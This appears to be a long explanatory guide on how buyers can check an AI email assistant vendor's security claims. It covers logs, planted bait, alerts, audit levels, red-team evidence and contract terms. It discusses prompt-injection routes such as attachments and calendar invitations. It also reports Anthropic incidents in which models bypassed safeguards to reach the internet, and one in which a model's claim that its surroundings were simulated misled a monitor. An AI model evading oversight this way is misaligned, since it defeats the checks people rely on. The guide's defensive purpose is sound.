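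The buyer should keep its own copy of the logs where the assistant's account can't alter it. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers in the Drift theft deleted records of their searches to avoid detection. Other logs survived for investigators to use.

A program can check the whole log for failures that follow a simple rule. If it compares every outgoing message with the list of approvals, it can find a single unapproved message among millions within minutes. Other failures need a person to read the record, such as a reply that gives one customer another customer's price. Suppose the company makes 10,000 requests a week and an employee reads 300 of them, chosen at random:

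| Share of requests that go wrong | Failures a week | Chance of finding one in a week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 95% | 1 week |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% | 4 weeks |
| 0.01% | 1 | 3% | 33 weeks |

These figures assume that the reader recognises every failure, and they cover ordinary errors rather than attacks.

Logs help only if someone examines them, and even then a search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models also had internet access. One of the missed transcripts contained a serious incident from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

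### Planted test data

A company can plant data that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as a file containing a fake password, and set an alert for any attempt to use it. The Drift thieves were looking for passwords and cloud access keys, so a fake key in a customer's records could have revealed the theft as soon as they tried the key.

For the email assistant, the bait belongs where an injected instruction to "find passwords" would lead. Suppose 100 attacks arrive each week, one succeeds, and half of the successful attackers steal the bait and try to use it. The company would learn of the problem after about two weeks on average, but the bait would not expose an attacker who wanted only the price list.

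The company can also plant attacks. Suppose it sends 20 different injections a day to a test mailbox, and each succeeds independently at the same rate. If that rate is 10%, the company has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success on the first day. At 1%, the first success would take five or six days on average, and at 0.1% about 50. Planted attacks are therefore useful for noticing that an update has badly weakened the assistant, but they are a poor way to verify the vendor's 99% figure.

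Planted data works best for testing rules written in ordinary code. If a company had put a labelled email containing a unique phrase in each folder and asked Copilot Chat about the phrases every morning, it would probably have found the labelling error within a day of its appearance.

### Outside reports and bug bounties

Many vendors invite outsiders to report security flaws, and some pay for valid reports through a bug bounty. Researchers search for weaknesses deliberately, so they can find ones that random tests would almost never hit. For example, an email format that occurs once in a million messages but always defeats the assistant is a serious flaw, and a skilled researcher may find it in an afternoon.

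However, the number of outside reports can't establish a product's failure rate. A vendor may receive many reports because its product is weak or because it pays well for them, and it may receive none because nobody looked or because its rules exclude prompt injection. The buyer should ask what the rules cover, how many valid injection reports the vendor received last year, and how long it took to fix each one.

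Incidents come to light at very different speeds. Users publicly reported the malicious LiteLLM versions on the day of the upload, and Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, passed the warning to a security mailing list that evening. This was partly luck. According to the security company Trend Micro, people noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed their machines. The fix for EchoLeak came about four months after the private report, and customers heard of the flaw a month after that. The email assistant's buyer should expect a similar delay for a subtle flaw, and may be exposed without knowing it in the meantime.

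### Alerts on unusual tool use

An alert can work within seconds and can prevent harm if it runs before the action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For the email assistant, an alert might trigger when the assistant searches for passwords immediately after reading a stranger's email, or addresses a confidential attachment to someone the company has never written to.

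An alert checks every action, so it can detect even a single failure if the failure looks unusual. The main constraint is false alarms. Suppose one of a week's 10,000 requests is a successful attack, and the alert catches 90% of successful attacks but also goes off on 1% of normal requests. Staff would have to investigate about 100 false alarms for each real one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they would have to investigate about ten, which one person could handle.

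Alerts should depend on the model's actions rather than its explanations. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had reported in July, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst case, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. An injected email could similarly lead the assistant to write that a manager had approved the transfer, and a monitor could accept that too.

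Vendors may also report how well a new alert handles past incidents. Anthropic's latest blocking tools stopped every case in the October report, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Stopping known cases is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't show how many new ones the tools would catch.

An alert on the assistant's tool calls would also miss a theft like the one at Salesloft, because someone with a stolen token doesn't go through the assistant. The buyer needs a separate alert in its own mail system for when the assistant's account logs in from an unfamiliar address or downloads far more mail than usual.

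## How to conduct an assessment of an AI vendor

An assessment should end with a decision on each of the vendor's claims and a record of the reasons. Researchers have recently worked out how outsiders could audit the largest AI developers. Such an audit would cost far more than most companies would spend on an email assistant, but several of its ideas also work for ordinary products.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

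*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers, the companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. The level shows how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given the auditors' access and methods. The costs in the table are the researchers' rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditors can examine | What deception they can rule out |
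|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, by sending queries with the safety filters on and off; a little internal information | None, because they take the company's statements largely at face value |
| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, unredacted safety documents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Selective reporting of good test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
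| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to look into any decision | Most concealment, unless the company compromises the monitoring or several parties collude |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records of computer use and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by a determined company, except by completely new methods |

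At level 1, auditors might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they might report that they had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the rules for releasing the model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers because auditors can already do it and it gives outsiders more evidence than the company's own claims. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, whose models are likely to pose new risks first. Demanding more than auditors can deliver would encourage them to do less thorough work.

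Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible because auditors would need to know that the company had shown them everything, which is very hard to prove when an employee can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors would also need to see information that the company has good reason to protect. Finally, they would have to monitor the company continuously, since someone can switch off a safety feature in a moment. In January 2026 the researchers guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

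One suggestion for continuous monitoring is to place auditors inside the company. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Other evaluators get far less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says they often need at least 20.

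### What auditors miss when they can only send queries

With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this limits an audit in several ways. The results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try and, as in red-teaming, finding no failures doesn't prove that there are none. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately, so an effective filter may hide the fact that the model behind it obeys almost every planted instruction.

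"White-box" access lets the auditor study the model's internals and calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which makes searching for attacks much more efficient. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether the developer removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to display it. Casper and colleagues add a third kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers the documents, code, data and internal test results behind the system.

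*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which lets an auditor query the system, should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since an auditor who reads the documents still needs to check how the product behaves.

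The email assistant's buyer is unlikely to get white-box access. If the vendor rents its model, it doesn't have this access itself. But the vendor can show the buyer the assistant's standing instructions, its filter settings and the attacks that beat earlier versions. It can also provide a test account with the filter switched off, so that the buyer can largely test the parts separately.

### Assessing the process as well as the product

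*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for assessing AI systems at ordinary organisations. The paper calls this assurance rather than auditing because the assessor examines both how people built the system and how it performs, during development and afterwards.

The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the leaders who commissioned the system to the people it affects. Next, the assessor interviews them and collects data, code and documents. They then use a scoring guide to rate the process and the outcome separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", at each stage of the system's life. Finally, they give the whole system one of four grades, the first of which is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation".

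That grade is worth copying because it separates a product that failed a test from one the assessor couldn't examine. Brundage and colleagues go further and say auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

There is still little evidence that the method works. Kim and colleagues tried it on a private firm's retired tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people about the two systems and asked six experts what they thought of the method. They describe the results as exploratory, and they didn't test whether a better process leads to a better system, so a vendor with an excellent process could still sell an assistant that is easy to attack.

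### Which ideas carry over to an ordinary product

Brundage and colleagues wrote about frontier developers and say they don't directly address companies that build on others' models. RockCyber's *Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* (2026), a consultancy's guide for buyers, advises them to drop the level numbers but still ask the underlying questions of who produced the evidence and what they could see. This is good advice. A single level wouldn't suit the email assistant, because the evidence for its approval step may be excellent while the evidence for its resistance to injection is poor.

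The warning about "abstraction errors" also applies here. An auditor makes this error by drawing a conclusion about a whole company or system after examining only one part. For example, the email assistant's vendor might offer a preview edition with wider permissions than the standard one. A favourable report on the standard edition would mislead a customer using the preview.

The search for secret training runs doesn't apply here, since most vendors don't train large models. A vendor can still deceive the buyer, but the buyer can sometimes make the deception irrelevant with little effort, for example by enforcing the approval rule on its own mail server.

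Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. That requirement is reasonable for behavioural claims but matters much less for structural ones.

RockCyber ranks outside assessments with access to private information first, followed by explicit claims with evidence for each, and then the vendor's own descriptions of its model. This ranking leaves out the buyer's own tests. If a vendor claims that no mail leaves without approval, an afternoon spent trying to send unapproved mail may give the buyer better evidence than an outsider's general report on the vendor.

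Buyers can now purchase some third-party audits of ordinary AI products, though RockCyber wrote in May 2026 that they couldn't yet do so. AIUC-1 certification includes tests of AI agents, and in October the British Standards Institution (BSI) began testing finished products built on language models, including the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* lists measures such as correct answers and good summaries, but not resistance to prompt injection. A buyer should ask whether the vendor's test covered prompt injection.

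### Ranking the use and setting the minimum evidence

Before reading anything from the vendor, the buyer should examine its own use of the product. It needs to know what the assistant can read, whether that could include text written by strangers, what the assistant can do without human involvement, and whether anyone could notice and undo any damage it causes.

The buyer should rank each use of an AI system by its worst plausible outcome rather than by the probability of that outcome, because the vendor's claims about probability are part of what the buyer is assessing. An assistant that reads emails from strangers, searches confidential files and sends replies is a high-harm use, even if the vendor says that attacks almost never succeed. A low-harm use would be an assistant that sorts newsletters and can't send anything.

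Next, the buyer lists the vendor's statements and sorts them into process, data-handling, structural and behavioural claims. Some statements will need splitting. For example, "Our secure AI never shares your data without permission" contains a structural claim about what the system allows and perhaps a data-handling claim about the vendor's suppliers. If the vendor can't say what "secure" means, the buyer should cross out the word.

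The buyer can then set the minimum evidence required for each type of claim. Setting it before reading the vendor's documents makes it harder to lower the standard for a product that the buyer's organization already wants.

| Type of claim | Minimum for a low-harm use | Minimum for a high-harm use |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A written answer | An auditor's test of that particular control over a recent period |
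| Data handling | A written answer and a contract term | A test of deletion in every place the vendor stores data, and written terms from its suppliers |
| Structural | A description of what enforces the rule | Direct tests of every route, and a review of the code or settings |
| Behavioural | A summary of the vendor's own tests | Adaptive attacks on the whole product by outsiders, with raw counts, and a smaller test by the buyer |

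The buyer should also list important subjects the vendor has made no claims about. The email assistant's vendor doesn't say how it stores the access tokens for its customers' mailboxes, even though thieves who stole such tokens from Salesloft did far more known harm than most prompt injections.

### Testing in the customer's own configuration

A vendor usually tests its product with its own settings, and the customer's settings may be riskier. The buyer should therefore create a test mailbox with the same permissions, connected apps and mail rules as a real employee's, but with invented files.

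The structural tests come first because they are quick and their results affect everything else. The tester tries to get a marked file out of the company by every route. If the assistant can't send anything without approval, a successful injection will do much less damage.

The buyer can then send the assistant new attacks of its own. If 60 different attacks all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below about 5%. A test of this size doesn't confirm the vendor's 99% figure, but it would reveal a serious problem. If 10% of attacks worked, all 60 would fail in only about one in 550 such tests.

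Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. One page is enough for the email assistant. The buyer might write that one message sent without approval refutes the approval claim, and that if more than two of 60 injections succeed, the purchase will stop until the vendor explains why.

### A completed assessment of the email assistant

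Suppose a buyer wants the assistant for its sales team. Salespeople receive mail from strangers and can open confidential files, so this is a high-harm use. The vendor supplies a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the year to 30 June, a completed questionnaire, a description of the approval step and a red-team report from May. The vendor changed its model in June, and the buyer completes its own tests in October.

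As in the earlier example, 80 of the red team's 8,000 attempts succeeded. Attachments accounted for 2,000 of the attempts and 70 of the successes.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor reviews staff access every quarter | The auditor checked all four reviews and found no exceptions | The report ends in June | Accept once the vendor supplies the record of its September review |
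| The vendor deletes prompts after 30 days | "Yes" in the questionnaire | The auditor's report covers only security and didn't test deletion; the model's supplier may keep its own copies | Not established; allow only price lists and product documents until the vendor passes a deletion test and supplies its supplier's terms |
| No mail leaves without a person's approval | A description and a trial account | The server blocked unapproved messages, replies and forwards, but a calendar invitation carried a file's text to an outside address | Reject as stated; remove access to the calendar, hold outgoing mail on the buyer's own server, and repeat the test |
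| The assistant resists 99% of prompt injections | The red-team report from May | The testers attacked the old model, and 3.5% of attempts through attachments succeeded | Not established; switch off attachments, require new attacks on the current model within 60 days, and assume that some injections will work |
| No claim about mailbox tokens | Engineers say in an interview that they encrypt the tokens | Nobody outside the vendor has checked, and a thief could read every connected mailbox | Connect only a few mailboxes, set an alert for unusual logins, and require an outside review before expanding |

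The company approves the assistant for 20 sales mailboxes for 90 days, if the repeated test of the approval step succeeds. It refuses to connect the finance director's mailbox. The head of sales signs for the remaining risk, because that person can decide whether the time saved is worth the risk.

Switching off attachments helps, but the approval step is still necessary. Of 6,000 attempts through the other routes, 10 succeeded, or about 0.17%. If the new model is equally resistant and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about an 81% chance of at least one success. The company therefore relies mainly on its mail server and on salespeople reading what they approve.

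Another buyer could reach a different decision from the same evidence. A firm that wants the assistant only to summarise public newsletters could accept it almost immediately, since the assistant would have no confidential data for a successful injection to expose and no way to send data out.

### Recording when the conclusion holds

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit should state the conditions behind its conclusion and lapse when they no longer hold. The email assistant's record could fit on one page:

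- Product: the standard edition, with its model version and the date of its standing instructions.
- Permissions: reading mail, searching two folders and creating drafts, but no attachments, calendar or file sharing.
- Users: 20 named sales mailboxes.
- The buyer's own controls: the approval rule on its mail server and the login alert.
- Evidence: the date of each test and report, who produced it, and what they could see.
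- Expiry: 90 days, or sooner if the model, instructions, tools, suppliers or use changes.
- Owner: the head of sales, and an administrator who can disconnect the assistant the same day.

The company needs the administrator to act when a condition fails. If the vendor announces a new model on Friday evening, the company needs to have already decided whether the assistant stays connected over the weekend.

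### Contract terms

A buyer has the most influence before signing, so the contract should guarantee access to the evidence it will need later. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) notes that AI systems can change in real time, which makes oversight harder. It tells buyers to combine due diligence with monitoring and a thorough understanding of the terms and conditions.

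| Term | What the email assistant's buyer should ask for | What a vague term would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Full audit and red-team reports, and an interview with engineers once a year and after any incident | A one-page summary of "reasonable information" |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, tool or supplier, and prompt notice of urgent fixes | A line in the release notes after the change |
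| Incident reporting | A first report within 72 hours of a suspected breach, including breaches at suppliers and successful injections against other customers | Silence until the vendor has confirmed that this customer lost data |
| Permission to test | Named test accounts, permitted methods, an emergency contact and a promise not to suspend the customer | Suspension for sending hostile emails to its own test mailbox |
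| Fresh evidence | A new red-team exercise after each change of model | The same report every year |

Notice of a change is of little use unless the buyer can respond to it, so the contract should let the buyer postpone the change, switch off the new feature, or leave with a refund. The right to leave matters most, because postponing may be impossible if the model's supplier withdraws the old version.

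Vendors can reasonably object to reporting every flaw immediately, because the details can help attackers before a fix is ready. The contract can instead require the vendor to tell customers quickly how to protect themselves, for example by switching off external images, and to explain the flaw after fixing it.

If the email assistant's vendor rents its model, the buyer may need permission to test from both the vendor and the model's supplier, because the attacks will also pass through the supplier's systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI developers' terms of service, which aim to deter misuse, can make honest researchers fear losing their accounts. Here, the supplier might suspend the vendor, so the vendor should check the supplier's rules before testing starts.

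The vendor should also agree not to use the buyer's attacks to train or adjust the product without the buyer's consent, so that the attacks remain useful for later tests.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want AI companies to "let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports both views, along with Siegel-Singh's proposal that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

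There are also good reasons for the vendor to pay. It benefits from the sales that a good report brings, and it can spread the cost across all its customers. For a small product, nobody else may be willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers, regulators, customers and industry levies, but they don't recommend any one of these because there is little evidence about which works.

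An evaluator that takes no fee from AI companies can still depend on them. The evaluation nonprofit METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, NPR reports. AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of several companies' models. Its funders include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

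When Schellman (2026) announced that it had become the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, it said it would collect audit evidence while AIUC would run the technical tests and issue the certificate. Schellman's involvement therefore doesn't make the attack tests independent of AIUC's business interests.

Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Brundage has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The email assistant's vendor could propose three qualified testers and let its customers choose one. The vendor would pay a fixed fee in advance, and the tester would send the full report to the vendor and the customers at the same time.

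### Confidentiality against access

Developers have good reason to limit what auditors see, because a thief who steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices at the large developers that belong to the forum. It supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they should be secure and fit for purpose, which leaves developers a lot of room to refuse.

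Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already let auditors see sensitive information. Auditors can work on the company's premises, use an interface that lets them analyse a model without copying it, and accept legal penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit, may be a greater risk than auditors.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can prepare for them. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested a small Gemini model inside protected hardware. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see their prompts or the responses.

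The trial still required some trust in Google. MINT Research reports that the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code, and that Google's own services verified the hardware's signed record. The protection added less than 5% to the computing work, but the legal agreements and code reviews took a lot of effort. The method protects the test questions but doesn't give auditors a deeper view of the model, so it addresses only part of Casper and colleagues' complaint.

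The email assistant's buyer has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the vendor can see the test attacks that pass through its servers. The buyer can hold back half of the attacks for the retest. If the assistant then resists the attacks the vendor has seen but not the new ones, the vendor has probably fixed those examples rather than the underlying weakness.

### Small vendors, small buyers and pooled assessments

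Even a level 1 audit could cost more than a young company earns in a year. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small startups might not launch products if they had to undergo even the lighter audits. Strict requirements could therefore leave buyers with a few large vendors, whose products aren't necessarily safer.

On the other hand, a vendor with five employees can have access to thousands of mailboxes, and a data theft harms customers just as much when the vendor is small. The best compromise is to base the requirements on the possible harm, so that small vendors can face lighter requirements by reducing it. For example, a vendor that can't afford a large red-team exercise can offer an edition that creates drafts but has no permission to send them. A buyer can check in a day that the permission is missing.

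Vendors can simply ignore requests from small buyers, and even specialist evaluators struggle to get cooperation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, and argued that the law should require outside evaluations. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but only for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In September California passed laws that set standards for organisations that verify AI systems and create a register of evaluators. These laws may make it easier to find a competent tester, but they don't require the email assistant's vendor to hire one.

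Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law.

The Decoder reports that Brundage thinks large customers could require audits before they buy, and insurers could require them before they provide cover. A small buyer can benefit from this by asking the vendor for the reports it has already given its largest customer.

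Small buyers can also pool their assessments. Brundage and colleagues argue that shared, independent assessments would lower the cost of checking AI products, particularly for organisations with little expertise. Suppose the email assistant has 200 customers and each spends 40 hours assessing it. Together they spend 8,000 hours, mostly on the same questions, and perhaps none tests it with a serious attack. If 30 of them paid $2,000 each, they would have $60,000 to hire a specialist team.

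The group would agree on the scope, choose the testers and negotiate access once. Every member would receive the full report, including the raw counts. Universities already share vendors' answers through the HECVAT questionnaire, so the main change would be to share tests as well. The vendor would also benefit, because it would answer one request instead of 30.

When customers split the cost of a test, some will wait for others to pay, although the group can limit this by giving non-members only a summary. If the testers overlook a route for attacks, such as calendar invitations, every member will miss it, so the group should change testers from time to time. A shared test also can't cover each member's permissions and mail rules, so each buyer will still need a day or two to check its own.

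If the vendor refuses even a group, RockCyber suggests that the buyer itself interview the vendor's staff and record the remaining risk with a named owner. Recording the risk is more honest than marking the question as resolved, but it doesn't make the product safer, so the buyer also has to limit what the assistant can read and send. A buyer that can't do this should not use the assistant for high-harm work.
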